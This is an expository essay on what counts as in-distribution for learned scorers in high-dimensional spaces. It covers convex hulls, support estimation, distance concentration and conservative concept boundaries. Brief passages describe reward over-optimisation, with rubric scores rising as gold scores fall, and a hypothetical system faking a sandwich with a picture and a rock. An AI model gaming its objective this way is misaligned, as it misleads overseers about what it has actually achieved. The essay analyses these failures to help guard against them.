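# What counts as in-distribution in high dimensions, and how it depends on the representation

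## A learned scorer, a search, and the rule to stay near the training data

An input is in-distribution for a machine-learning model when it comes from the same source as the model's training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. Models tend to be accurate on in-distribution inputs and can go badly wrong on others, so much of the advice on using them safely is about keeping their inputs in-distribution. It is surprisingly hard to say what that advice means when the inputs have many dimensions.

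The advice matters most in a search. Suppose engineers have simulated several thousand wings and want one with less drag than any of them. Simulating every possible wing would take too long, so they fit a model to the wings they have and use a computer to search for the shape the model rates highest. Chemists do the same with molecules. Companies that train language models do something similar when they fit a model to people's preferences between answers and then train the language model to give answers that score well. The fitted model is the *scorer*, an object the search proposes is a *candidate*, and the quantity the scorer estimates (drag, binding strength, what people actually want) is the *true objective*. The engineers know the true objective only for their training examples. When nobody can measure anything new during the search, the task is usually called offline model-based optimisation.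 *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) surveys the field.

Every scorer makes errors, and a search favours candidates whose errors raise their scores. If a search compares 10,000 equally good candidates using a scorer whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring candidate will look nearly 4 points better than it is. If we add 100 unfamiliar candidates that are no better than the rest, but on which the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will almost certainly be one of those 100, simply because the scorer is least accurate on them. Its score will be about 12 points too high. Kumar and Levine (2019) describe this failure in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* and add that it is worst for inputs such as natural images, where the valid inputs form a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space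 and most directions lead off it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a recent example of the typical curve in language models trained against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. It also tracks a more trusted "gold" score. In the medical experiment, both scores rise until about step 240, when the gold score peaks at 31.2%. The rubric score then keeps climbing to 72% while the gold score falls, and by step 600 the model is worse than at step 240. Rubric grades don't quite come from a model fitted to examples, but according to the paper, Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with learned reward models.

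Low error on a test set does not make a learned scorer safe to search. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicts well on the distribution it learned from is not guaranteed to predict well on the distribution that the optimised language model produces. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise theorems to this effect in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*. One concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a modest number of examples, and anyone with full access to such a function can minimise it easily. Yet no algorithm that works from a polynomial number of examples can guarantee to find a point whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum, a gap of half the entire range. This is because the position of the minimum depends on a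 detail that the examples almost never reveal. These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they concern worst cases built for proofs, and drag may be far better behaved.

### The rule as a constrained search

The common remedy is to forbid the search from straying. Write s(x) for the score of a candidate x, ν(x) for a number that measures how unlike the training examples x is, and τ for a threshold. The rule is then:

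maximise s(x) subject to ν(x) ≤ τ.

If τ is huge, the constraint has no effect. If ν is zero on the training examples and infinite everywhere else, the search can only return the best training example, which can be found without a scorer. Useful versions lie in between, where a stricter threshold makes the results more reliable but gives up some of the novelty that was the reason for searching.

The ideal ν would be the scorer's own error, |s(x) − f(x)|, where f is the true objective. Suppose that the error is at most ε for every candidate that passes the test, and let x̂ be the winner. Then for any other candidate x that passes,

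f(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − ε ≥ s(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε,

so the winner is truly within 2ε of the best candidate that passed. Unfortunately, computing the error at x takes f(x), and anyone who had f(x) could do without the scorer. In practice ν is a stand-in, computed without f(x), and the guarantee is only as good as the claim that a low ν means a small error. That claim is where the difficulty lies. Ordinary regression supplies s, and τ is a single number that one can set with held-out data.

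The stand-in can work in a small, well-understood space. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) built a database of 150,000 simulated cases, each with six numbers for the wing's shape and two for the flying conditions. Their ν is a distance from a design to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data, with a threshold fixed before the search began. Of the 16,384 wings searched, 2,998 met this threshold and the requirements on lift, loads and stability. The team then simulated 20 of these at three speeds each. The scorer's average error on those 60 runs was 0.0228 in normalised units, against 0.0223 on ordinary test data and 0.0595 on a set of deliberately extreme designs, so the search had not led to designs on which the scorer was unusually inaccurate. It is unclear how much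 the distance rule contributed, because the other requirements also restricted the search and the three speeds lay inside the range of the database. The team also had the advantage of working with eight physically meaningful variables that anyone modelling a wing would have picked.

Proteins, images and texts come with no such list, so papers use different substitutes. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) train a second network, a critic, to distinguish the search's proposals from the training data. A candidate passes if the critic rates it at least as in-distribution as the average training example. Taken literally, this means some training examples must fail the test unless the critic rates them all alike. Kumar and Levine use an inverse network, which maps a desired score and a random code to a candidate.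 They accept the candidate if the scorer gives it roughly the desired score and the code is not too improbable.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate constraint with a pessimistic scorer. During training, the method starts from known examples, takes 50 steps in whatever direction raises the score, and lowers the scores of the points it reaches. Although it doesn't use ν explicitly, it still depends on a notion of nearness, because the pessimism covers what 50 steps can reach, in whatever coordinates the steps use. These methods would admit different candidates, and the constrained problem offers no way to choose between them.

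### Distributions, samples and representations

A *distribution* assigns probabilities to sets of possible objects and describes the process behind the training data. A *sample* is the finite list of objects the process happened to produce. The *support* is the smallest closed set with probability 1 under the distribution, where "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. If a photographer lights forks from a random angle, with every angle between 0 and 90 degrees equally likely, the support for the angle is the whole interval, including both ends, but 1,000 photographs contain at most 1,000 different angles.

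The search has access only to the sample, not to the full support. If a factory makes a six-tined fork once in every thousand on average, six-tined forks are in the support, but a random sample of 1,000 forks has a 37% chance of containing none. A candidate unlike anything in the data may therefore still be in-distribution in the strict sense, and the data alone can't show whether it is.

A *representation* is a map φ from objects to lists of numbers, and the word also refers to the numbers themselves. For example, φ might map a photograph to its pixel values or a molecule to counts of its fragments. When a neural network learns φ, the representation is called an *embedding* and usually consists of the activations of one of the network's layers. Nearly every novelty measure operates on φ(x) rather than on x, so the choice of φ, deliberate or not, comes before the definition of ν.

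Some representations are invertible, so the object can be recovered from the numbers, but they can still change the distances between objects. For example, a fork 30 mm wide can be described by its number of tines or by the width available per tine, which is 7.5 mm for four tines, 6 mm for five and 5 mm for six. Either number determines the other. But the step from five tines to six is as large as the step from four to five when measured by count, and a third smaller when measured by width.

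Other representations are many-to-one, meaning that they map different objects to the same point. The set of all objects that share a point is a *fibre*. Taylor et al. (2016) give the example of a system that must put a sandwich in a room. People judge its success by how close the state of the room is, in some representation, to a state known to contain a sandwich. The system could put a sandwich there, or it could hold a printed picture of one in front of the camera and lay a rock of the right weight on the scale. If φ keeps only the current camera image and the weight, both resulting states lie in the same fibre.

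If φ(x) = φ(x′), then any ν computed from φ gives x and x′ the same value. So when x′ is a training example, the search rule treats x as equally familiar, even if x is new in ways that φ discards. Lowering τ does not help, because any threshold that excludes x also excludes x′.

### The six-tined fork

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a January 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks from pictures of forks with three to five tines, and is then given a picture of one with six. The new fork's material and overall shape are ordinary, as are the viewing angle and lighting, but its number of tines is outside the range in the training data.

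The post's author, who had worked for two decades in a laboratory that trained such networks, compares the training data to an island. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the shore. If training covered three and five tines but not four, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with data on both sides. The six-tined fork is in a bay, with data on every side but one. A two-tined wooden fork, lit strangely and seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea. The author expects networks to do badly on cases in the bay, but offers this as an illustration and reports no test results.

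The map depends on someone having listed the directions. If the representation leaves out the tine count, the bay disappears, because the six-tined fork then falls in the middle of the island. We can write a plausible list for cutlery, but a reader of the post commented that nobody seems able to do so for language models. The reader had asked researchers for a couple of years without finding a good way to identify what is in- or out-of-distribution. The concept didn't seem empty, since the reader could name inputs that were clearly one or the other, but the obvious measure, how low a probability the model itself assigns to a text, looked circular. The post's proposal depends on knowing the "relevant dimensions", but when asked what they were, the author answered: "I don't know, and I don't think anyone else does either". This is only one forum exchange, so it may not represent the field.

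A more mechanical proposal in an earlier thread, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, has the same gap. A commenter suggested shutting a robot down whenever an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, had too high a reconstruction error. If a factory robot wandered through the emergency exit, it would meet daylight and open sky, the reconstruction would fail, and the robot would stop. The reply gave the example of a new machine on the factory floor with some AI of its own. This machine might look and move enough like other machines to compress well, in which case the robot would keep running even though it had never trained alongside another AI.

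### The conservative concept boundary

In alignment writing, the rule goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. He starts with a guessing game in which someone thinks of a set of numbers and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, with nine members, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still, with seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible but useless for finding a new instance. Yudkowsky wants a boundary that is simple and, subject to that, includes as little as possible.

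The number 9 plays the same role in this game as the six-tined fork. It is odd and of ordinary size, like the training numbers, and differs from them only in not being prime. Whether a cautious learner excludes it depends on whether the learner has the concept "prime".

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that is shown five burritos and five other things, then asked for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If the system learns the simplest distinction, it won't necessarily exclude poison unless the negative examples included a poisoned burrito, and an example poisoned with botulinum may not teach it to exclude ricin. The hope is that a system told to stay close to the positive examples will avoid even poisons that nobody thought to list, because none of the five burritos contained any. Yudkowsky specifies that the sixth burrito must be close to the other burritos, not just to pictures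 of them, since a poisoned one can look identical. A camera image is a many-to-one representation, in the sense used above, and whether the burrito is poisoned is part of the information it loses. He also warns that a powerful search will amount to a search for loopholes in the definition of "conservative", so the definition has to withstand it.

Taylor et al. give the example of a system that sees 10,000 screwdrivers and should produce a fairly average one, not an extremely tiny one that is cheaper to make. They consider measuring similarity only on the important features, as found by an automatic method such as an autoencoder, but note that the autoencoder may wrongly match some strange objects to the examples. They are unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts are a natural kind.

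That uncertainty arises because choosing ν means deciding, explicitly or not, which features to measure nearness in and how near is near enough for the scorer's purpose. A rule about nearness can take account of tine count, primality or poison only if the representation includes them. It is an open question whether the world favours some features over others, as the idea of "natural abstractions" suggests. For a scorer that has to tell metal cutlery from wooden, a sixth tine is no more of a novelty than a scratch on the handle, but for one that has to predict what people would call a fork, it may be the only thing about the candidate that matters.

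## Support and convex hull when the data are sparse

Taken literally, in-distribution means inside the support. The training process has probability zero of producing anything outside it, and the definition needs no threshold. Most changes of representation also don't affect which objects count as in-distribution. If φ is invertible and continuous in both directions, it maps the support of the objects exactly onto the support of their descriptions. For example, the same forks are in the support whether we describe them by tine count or by width per tine.

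A sample can miss far more of the support than the occasional six-tined fork. Suppose one factory makes only forks with three to five tines, and a second makes the same forks but replaces one in every billion with an object of random shape. The second factory's support contains every possible shape, but a million objects from it have a 99.9% chance of all being ordinary forks. In that case, a buyer can't tell which factory they came from.

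Adding even a little Gaussian noise to measurements also makes their density positive everywhere, so the support becomes the whole space. Suppose a gauge with a standard error of 0.1 mm measures forks that are all exactly 30 mm wide. A reading of 40 mm is 100 standard errors from the true width, and its density is about 10^2171 times lower than at the peak, but not zero. A search that has to stay inside this support can go anywhere, and two sources of data that never overlap in practice can have the same support.

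One can get a usable estimate of the support by drawing a ball of some radius around each training example and treating everything inside the balls as supported. The estimate depends on the radius and on how distance is measured, although the true support depends on neither. Suppose the training examples are forks 30 mm wide with three, four and five tines, and the radius equals the largest gap between neighbouring examples. Measured by tine count, the largest gap is 1, so the estimate includes forks with two and six tines but excludes seven. Measured by width per tine, the examples sit at 10, 7.5 and 6 mm, and the largest gap is 2.5 mm. The estimate then includes anything from 3.5 to 12.5 mm, which covers forks with six, seven and eight tines but not two.

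### Counting cells

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of features. If we divide each feature into ten bins, two features give 100 cells and ten features give 10^10. A million training examples can then occupy at most one cell in 10,000. If the data were spread evenly, a rule that accepts only examples in occupied cells would reject at least 99.99% of new examples from the same source. Coarser bins only postpone the problem, since 100 features with two bins each already give about 10^30 cells.

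Features in real data are correlated, so the examples concentrate in a small share of the cells and the true coverage is better than this count suggests. It is hard to know how much better, because an empty cell may represent something impossible or something that hasn't been sampled yet.

Predictions in an empty cell can still be accurate. With ten bins for each of its eight variables, the glider-wing database of 150,000 cases fills at most 0.15% of the cells, yet its scorer was accurate on the wings that the search found. Presumably lift and drag change smoothly enough for the neighbouring cases to determine them. The positions of the training examples can't confirm this assumption about the true objective.

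### The convex hull

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. It requires no radius or bins. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the hull as a way to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution samples, but warns that in high dimensions most points fall outside it.

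Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tests whether a point is in the hull by looking for a flat surface with the point on one side and all the training examples on the other. The point is outside the hull exactly when such a surface exists, which means that some weighted sum of its features is higher than the same sum for every training example. A fork that is neither the longest nor the lightest in the collection can still be outside the hull if it is the longest for its weight. More features give an object more ways to be extreme, and with hundreds of features almost every new object has at least one weighted sum that is higher than that of every training example.

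The best-known measurements come from Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They call a prediction interpolation if the new point is in the hull of the training set and extrapolation otherwise, and they argue that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They first simulated three kinds of data and measured how many examples were needed to keep a fixed share of new points inside the hull. For Gaussian data that filled all the dimensions, this number grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it made no difference. For data on a single curve that bent through all the dimensions, the growth was again exponential, even though one number is enough to locate a point on the curve. The number of examples needed therefore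 depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the data.

They then turned to embeddings. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, turned each picture into 512 numbers. The team picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and counted how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, they used a million training pictures and 100,000 test pictures:

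| Representation | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection of the pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

All of these test pictures are in-distribution in the ordinary sense, so a novelty test based on the hull would reject 99% of legitimate inputs using only 30 features. With all 512 it would reject at least as many, because a point that is a weighted average of the training points in every feature is also one in any subset of the features. Adding features can therefore move a point out of the hull but never into it, while leaving out enough of them can bring a candidate inside.

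Training the network did not help, since with 30 numbers per image, the random projection kept far more images inside the hull than the pretrained network did. The results also varied between datasets. With the pretrained network, 14% of MNIST's images of handwritten digits were still inside the hull at that size.

### How many examples the hull needs

Balestriero and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi. As they state it, if N training points fall uniformly at random in a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new random point lies in their hull tends to 1 when N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 when N is below it. For d = 100 this threshold is about 10^13. But a threshold near 2^(d/2) appears to belong to a different event, in which none of the N points lies in the hull of the others. A short calculation shows that N must be far larger than this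 before the hull is likely to contain a single new point.

Take a ball of radius 1 and a new point at distance r from its centre. Cut the ball with a flat surface through the new point, at right angles to the line from the centre. If none of the N training points lies in the cap beyond the cut, the new point can't be a weighted average of them, except in the limiting case where points lie exactly on the cut. The cap fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − r²), so it holds at most a share (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the volume. Hence

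P(new point is in the hull) ≤ N(1 − r²)^(d/2).

In 100 dimensions, half the volume of the unit ball lies beyond r = 0.993. For a point at that radius, the bound on the probability of lying in the convex hull of N examples is about N × 10^−93, which is below 10^−74 even with a billion billion examples.

Averaged over all positions of the new point, the bound is N divided by the binomial coefficient C(d, d/2), or about N × 10^−29 for d = 100. This average is much higher than the bound at the median position because rare points well inside the ball contribute most of it. With 10^13 examples, the average bound is still only about 10^−16, whereas the theorem as stated puts the probability close to 1. The calculation also suggests where 2^(d/2) comes from. Each of the N points has a chance of at most roughly N × 2^−d of lying in the hull of the others, so the expected number of such points is at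 most about N² × 2^−d, which stays below 1 until N reaches roughly 2^(d/2).

The hull criterion still fails after the error is corrected, because the correct number of points required is larger. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, quote a result by Pivovarov that the hull of N uniform points fills a negligible share of the ball until N is about d^(d/2), and nearly all of it beyond that. This share is the chance that a new uniform point lies inside the hull. For a cube, the threshold is about 2.14^d. Taking these limits as rough guides at d = 100, the ball needs 10^100 points and the cube 10^33. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) also finds that the ball needs more than exponentially many points. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, show that the requirement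 is at least exponential for log-concave distributions, a broad class of single-peaked distributions.

The gap between the cube and the ball comes from the representation. A nonlinear, invertible change of coordinates can turn evenly spread data in a cube into evenly spread data in a ball. The objects stay the same, but the number of examples needed to surround a typical new one rises by a factor of about 10^67.

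The hull does reach the middle of the data with relatively few samples. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) generalises the argument about the cap. It defines the depth of a point as the smallest probability that the distribution gives to any half-space containing the point. If N is the number of samples that gives the point an even chance of being in the hull, then N times the depth always lies between 1/2 and 3d + 1, where d is the dimension. Shallow points therefore need far more samples than deep ones. For the mean of a log-concave distribution, *Hypercontractivity Meets Random Convex Hulls* (2022) gives an upper bound on N of about 3e times the dimension, which is 816 samples in 100 dimensions.

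A convex hull constraint works backwards for a cautious search, because it can allow points far from almost all the examples while ruling out new samples from the same distribution. In the 100-dimensional ball, the hull of 816 points probably contains the distribution's mean, which is nearly a full radius away from almost every example. Similarly, the hull of a thousand photographs always contains their average, which is a grey blur, but almost certainly excludes the next photograph from the same camera.

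### In which space should one look?

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but argues that Balestriero and colleagues applied it in the wrong space. A layer may have hundreds of activations that still lie on a surface of only a few dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then trained an autoencoder to compress the 128 activations of the last hidden layer to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. To see how many numbers were enough, Bonnasse-Gahot fed the reconstructed activations back into the classifier. With four to eight numbers, the classifier was about as accurate as before, and the vast majority of test images were inside the convex hull of the training data. With 16 numbers, about half were.

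The low dimension alone explains some of this result. In experiments by Balestriero and colleagues, roughly nine in ten test images were inside the hull when the team kept ten of a network's activations at random. A high share inside the hull at eight dimensions is therefore weak evidence that a space is the right one. The classifier still worked with the eight numbers, which is better evidence because it suggests that they contained nearly everything it used to tell the classes apart. A different true objective might depend on information they left out.

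Yousefzadeh found that in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, every test image was outside the hull of the training set, even in a layer with only 64 dimensions. In pixel space, the farthest test image was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away from the hull, which Yousefzadeh regards as moderate extrapolation. The result for the network's layers is compatible with Bonnasse-Gahot's, because a hull in the activations and a hull in the coordinates of a curved sheet within them are different sets.

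Bonnasse-Gahot illustrates the difference with two neurons that each respond to a stimulus z with a bell-shaped curve. Suppose the responses are e^(−z²) and e^(−(z−1)²), and the training examples are z = 0 and z = 1. A test stimulus at z = 0.5 is halfway between the examples, so it is in their hull. The examples have responses (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1), while the test stimulus has (0.78, 0.78). The two responses add up to 1.37 for both examples, and so for every weighted average of them, but to 1.56 for the test stimulus, which is therefore outside the hull of the examples' responses.

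Stretching, rotating or shifting the coordinates could not have done this. Such maps have the form φ(x) = Ax + b and are called affine. When the weights αᵢ add up to 1,

φ(Σ αᵢxᵢ) = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ),

so a weighted average stays the same weighted average. If the map is invertible, points outside the hull stay outside too. Hull membership is therefore independent of units, which is more than one can say for distance. But it is only as meaningful as the choice among curved descriptions, and neural networks are in the business of making those.

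A curved map can also place distant points among the training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of learning sin x from values of x between −π and π. If the features are sin x and cos x, points beyond π fall on the same circle as the training data, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. Strictly, with finitely many examples, a new point on the circle is still just outside the polygon that joins them. With 1,000 evenly spaced examples, it is outside by at most 0.000005 of the radius, which is negligible, but a yes-or-no test still rejects it.

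Whether the circle is a good representation depends on the function. Between −π and π, the sine differs by less than 0.01 from a polynomial of degree 9, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. With a little noise, both functions fit the training data about equally well, so someone who chooses the circle is assuming that the pattern repeats.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being inside the hull matters less than being close to a training example. In the 16-dimensional space, where about half the test images were inside the hull, distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor of whether the network classified an image correctly. The effect of being inside the hull was inconsistent across experiments. The simpler networks on CIFAR-10 did not fit the pattern under some distance measures, though they were also poor classifiers. All these measurements were made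 on small image classifiers in 2021 and 2022, so the percentages may not apply to current networks. The inequalities about hulls still hold, but they do not determine what a current network's embedding looks like.

### Directions in which the data never varied

Both sides of that argument treat everything outside the hull alike. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides this outside region in two using the affine hull, the set of weighted sums of the data points whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative or larger than 1. For two points, the convex hull is the segment between them and the affine hull is the whole line through them. Reaching a candidate on the line but beyond the segment requires extrapolation. If the candidate is off the line, Ord calls the task hyperpolation, and the candidate differs from the data in some respect in which the data do not vary.

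Suppose every fork in the training set is made of the same steel, with density c. Adding any amount δ to a linear scorer's weight on density and subtracting δc from its constant term leaves every training prediction unchanged. For a wooden fork with density c + t, the same adjustment changes the score by δt. The training data don't constrain δ, so a search that can vary the material will exploit whatever weight on density the fitting procedure happened to produce.

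In Ord's own example, someone observes the values cos(√(x² + 400)) along the line y = −20 and has to predict the value at (0, 0). If y makes no difference, the answer is cos 20, or about 0.41. If the curve is a slice through circular ripples centred on (0, 0), the answer is 1. Ripples centred on (0, −40) fit the observed values equally well and give about −0.67. Ord argues that such predictions are still possible, because the full ripple has a simpler formula than its slice, and a preference for simplicity can pick it out. Interpolation and extrapolation also need some preference of this kind, as he points out, but between two nearby examples a modest assumption of smoothness narrows the answer a good deal, whereas off the line the prediction depends entirely on the preference.

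The affine hull has the same weakness as the support when used as a test for a search. In d dimensions, the affine hull of any d + 1 points in general position is the whole space. If measurement noise makes the recorded densities of the steel forks differ in the third decimal place, a wooden fork then formally counts as extrapolation, even though we have learnt nothing about wood. Ord himself asks whether it matters in practice that the data have exactly zero thickness in the new direction.

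When data lie near a curved surface, their convex hull can also include points far from any of them. Ord gives the example of mobile phone positions, which lie close to the Earth's surface. In ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, their hull is nearly the whole planet, so a phone 3,000 km beneath Paris would count as interpolation. In latitude, longitude and altitude, the same phone is far outside the recorded range of altitudes. Ord suggests measuring along the curved surface and treating departures from it as hyperpolation, but this requires knowing the surface, and on a sphere even the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation becomes unclear.

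*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applies a related idea to a trained network's tangent features, which are the rates at which its output for a given input would change as each parameter is adjusted. The theory predicts failure on inputs whose tangent features point in directions not covered by the training examples. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the classes used in training formed separate clusters in this space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Accuracy rose with similarity to the training data, but this correlation can't show that the missing directions caused the errors.

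*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) proposes a measure of how far a prediction extrapolates in a network's learned features, rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and relates it to the variance the model assigns to that prediction. The network treats its last-layer weights as uncertain, with the same prior standard deviation σ_w for every feature. If density were one of the learned features and never varied in training, the data would provide no information about its weight. A candidate whose density differed from the training value by t would then add σ_w²t² to the variance, so slight measurement noise would add almost nothing and a wooden fork would add a great deal. The model estimates σ_w from the training data as a whole, so applying it to density assumes that a unit of density matters about as much as a unit of the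 features that did vary.

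## Nearness depends on which features are compared

Like Fiedler and Lucia's variance, every distance involves an assumption about how much a unit of each feature matters. A weighted distance makes this assumption explicit:

d(x, x′)² = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)².

xⱼ is the value of feature j for the object x. The nonnegative weight wⱼ sets how much a difference in that feature counts.

The weights determine which objects are neighbours. Suppose the training set contains a five-tined fork 200 mm long and a three-tined fork 182 mm long, and a candidate has six tines and is 180 mm long. With both weights at 1 and lengths in millimetres, the candidate's squared distance is 1² + 20² = 401 to the five-tined fork and 3² + 2² = 13 to the three-tined one. With lengths in centimetres, the squared distances are 5 and about 9, so the five-tined fork becomes the nearest neighbour. Changing millimetres to centimetres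 has the same effect as dividing the weight on length by 100.

People usually avoid this dependence on units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the training set. But this also weights the features, because a given difference counts for more in a feature that varies little across the training examples, whether or not the true objective depends on that feature. A serial number counts as much as the number of tines, and if a table lists total length, handle length and package length, size is counted three times. The weights could instead come from the scorer's own feature importances, but they would then reflect the scorer's mistakes.

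### Distances in 10,000 dimensions

Equal weights cause a further problem when there are many features. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) showed that, under broad conditions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one as the number of dimensions grows. This effect, called distance concentration, appeared in real and synthetic data with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions, and it does not require the features to be independent. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) restates the condition for ordinary distance D, which is that the variance of D²/E[D²] tends to zero, where E[D²] is the average squared distance.

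Suppose each point has 10,000 independent coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The squared difference between two points in one coordinate has mean 2 and variance 8. Summed over all the coordinates, the squared distance averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of about 283, which is only 1.4% of the average. Among a million training examples, the nearest to a typical new point is about 137 away and the farthest about 146. In two dimensions, the farthest would be thousands of times as far away as the nearest.

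Suppose a candidate is ordinary in 9,999 coordinates but lies 5 standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one, which happens by chance in about one in 1.7 million draws of that coordinate. The squared difference in that coordinate then averages 26 instead of 2. This raises the candidate's squared distance to a training example by about 24, which is too small to detect against a standard deviation of 283. Averaging over the whole training set reduces the noise, but not enough to detect the shift, because random variation in the candidate's other coordinates still contributes a standard deviation of about 141.

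If we give the unusual coordinate a weight of 100, the excess rises to 2,400 while the standard deviation of the squared distance between ordinary points rises only to 400, so the candidate stands out clearly. But we had to know beforehand which coordinate to weight. Weighting any other coordinate would leave the excess at 24 and still raise the standard deviation to 400, which is worse than using equal weights.

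Checking every coordinate separately would also catch this candidate, since only about 0.6% of ordinary points have any coordinate more than 5 standard deviations from the mean. It would not catch a shift of 3 standard deviations, because an ordinary point has about 27 coordinates at least that extreme. The check also depends on the choice of axes. We can rotate the axes so that the shift of 5 standard deviations becomes a shift of 0.05 in each of the 10,000 new coordinates. Unweighted distances stay the same, but no coordinate looks unusual any more.

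Distances can still be useful despite distance concentration, and Beyer and colleagues caution against overinterpreting their results. Suppose the data form two groups whose means differ by half a standard deviation in every coordinate. The squared distance between members of different groups averages 22,500, almost 9 standard deviations above the average within a group, so the groups are easy to tell apart. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger argue in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases* that the case against nearest neighbours relies on overly restrictive assumptions. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions, and that many real datasets have a low intrinsic dimension, which weakens distance concentration.

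*The Curse Revisited* (2021) proposes calling distances meaningful when they are informative about the ground truth beneath the noise. By that definition, concentration alone doesn't make distances meaningless, because neighbours may still reflect the ground truth when noise dominates the distances. The result of a novelty test depends mainly on how the novelty is spread over the features. A test that uses an unweighted distance easily detects a candidate that differs slightly in thousands of features, but it can miss one that, like the six-tined fork, differs greatly in a single feature.

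### Is there a neutral choice of features?

It would be convenient if the objects themselves determined which features to compare and how to weight them. The physicist Satosi Watanabe argued in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969) that they do not. His argument, known as the ugly duckling theorem, has four premises:

1. The similarity of two objects is the number of predicates that are true of both.
2. Predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one.
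3. The list of predicates includes everything that one can build from its members with "and", "or" and "not", and it can tell any two objects apart.
4. Every predicate counts equally.

It follows that any two objects are exactly as similar as any other two. Take three forks, with four, five and six tines. By the second premise, a predicate amounts to the set of forks it is true of, and three forks form 2³ = 8 sets, including the empty one. The forks with four and five tines share "has fewer than six tines", those with five and six share "has more than four tines", and those with four and six share "has an even number of tines". Each pair also shares the predicate true of all three, "is a fork". No other set contains both forks of a pair, so any two forks share exactly 2 of the 8 predicates. With n objects, any two share 2^(n−2) of the 2^n predicates.

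The result follows from its premises by counting, so anyone who wants some objects to be more similar than others has to reject one of them. One option is to reject the third and keep only a short list of basic features, but which features are basic depends on how we describe the objects. For example, we could compare three forks: a steel one with four tines, a steel one with three, and a wooden one with three. If we list material and tine count, the wooden fork differs from the three-tined steel fork in one feature and from the four-tined fork in two.

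Suppose the manufacturer normally makes steel forks with four tines and wooden forks with three, and a catalogue lists each fork's material and whether it has the normal number of tines for that material. The catalogue contains the same information, since a reader can work out the tine count from it. But by the catalogue's two features, the wooden fork is closer to the four-tined steel fork, because both have the normal number of tines.

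The other option is to reject the fourth premise and give some predicates more weight than others. The theorem is usually taken to show that similarity depends on weights that don't come from logic.

The Mahalanobis distance weights differences by the inverse of the training set's covariance matrix. It isn't a neutral measure of nearness, even though it doesn't change under any invertible affine map, such as a change of units or a rotation. If 513 training examples have 512 features each, and no flat subspace of fewer dimensions contains them all, the Mahalanobis distance between any two of them is exactly 32, so no example has a nearest neighbour. With many more examples than features, the distances vary, but a difference counts heavily simply because the training examples rarely differ in that way.

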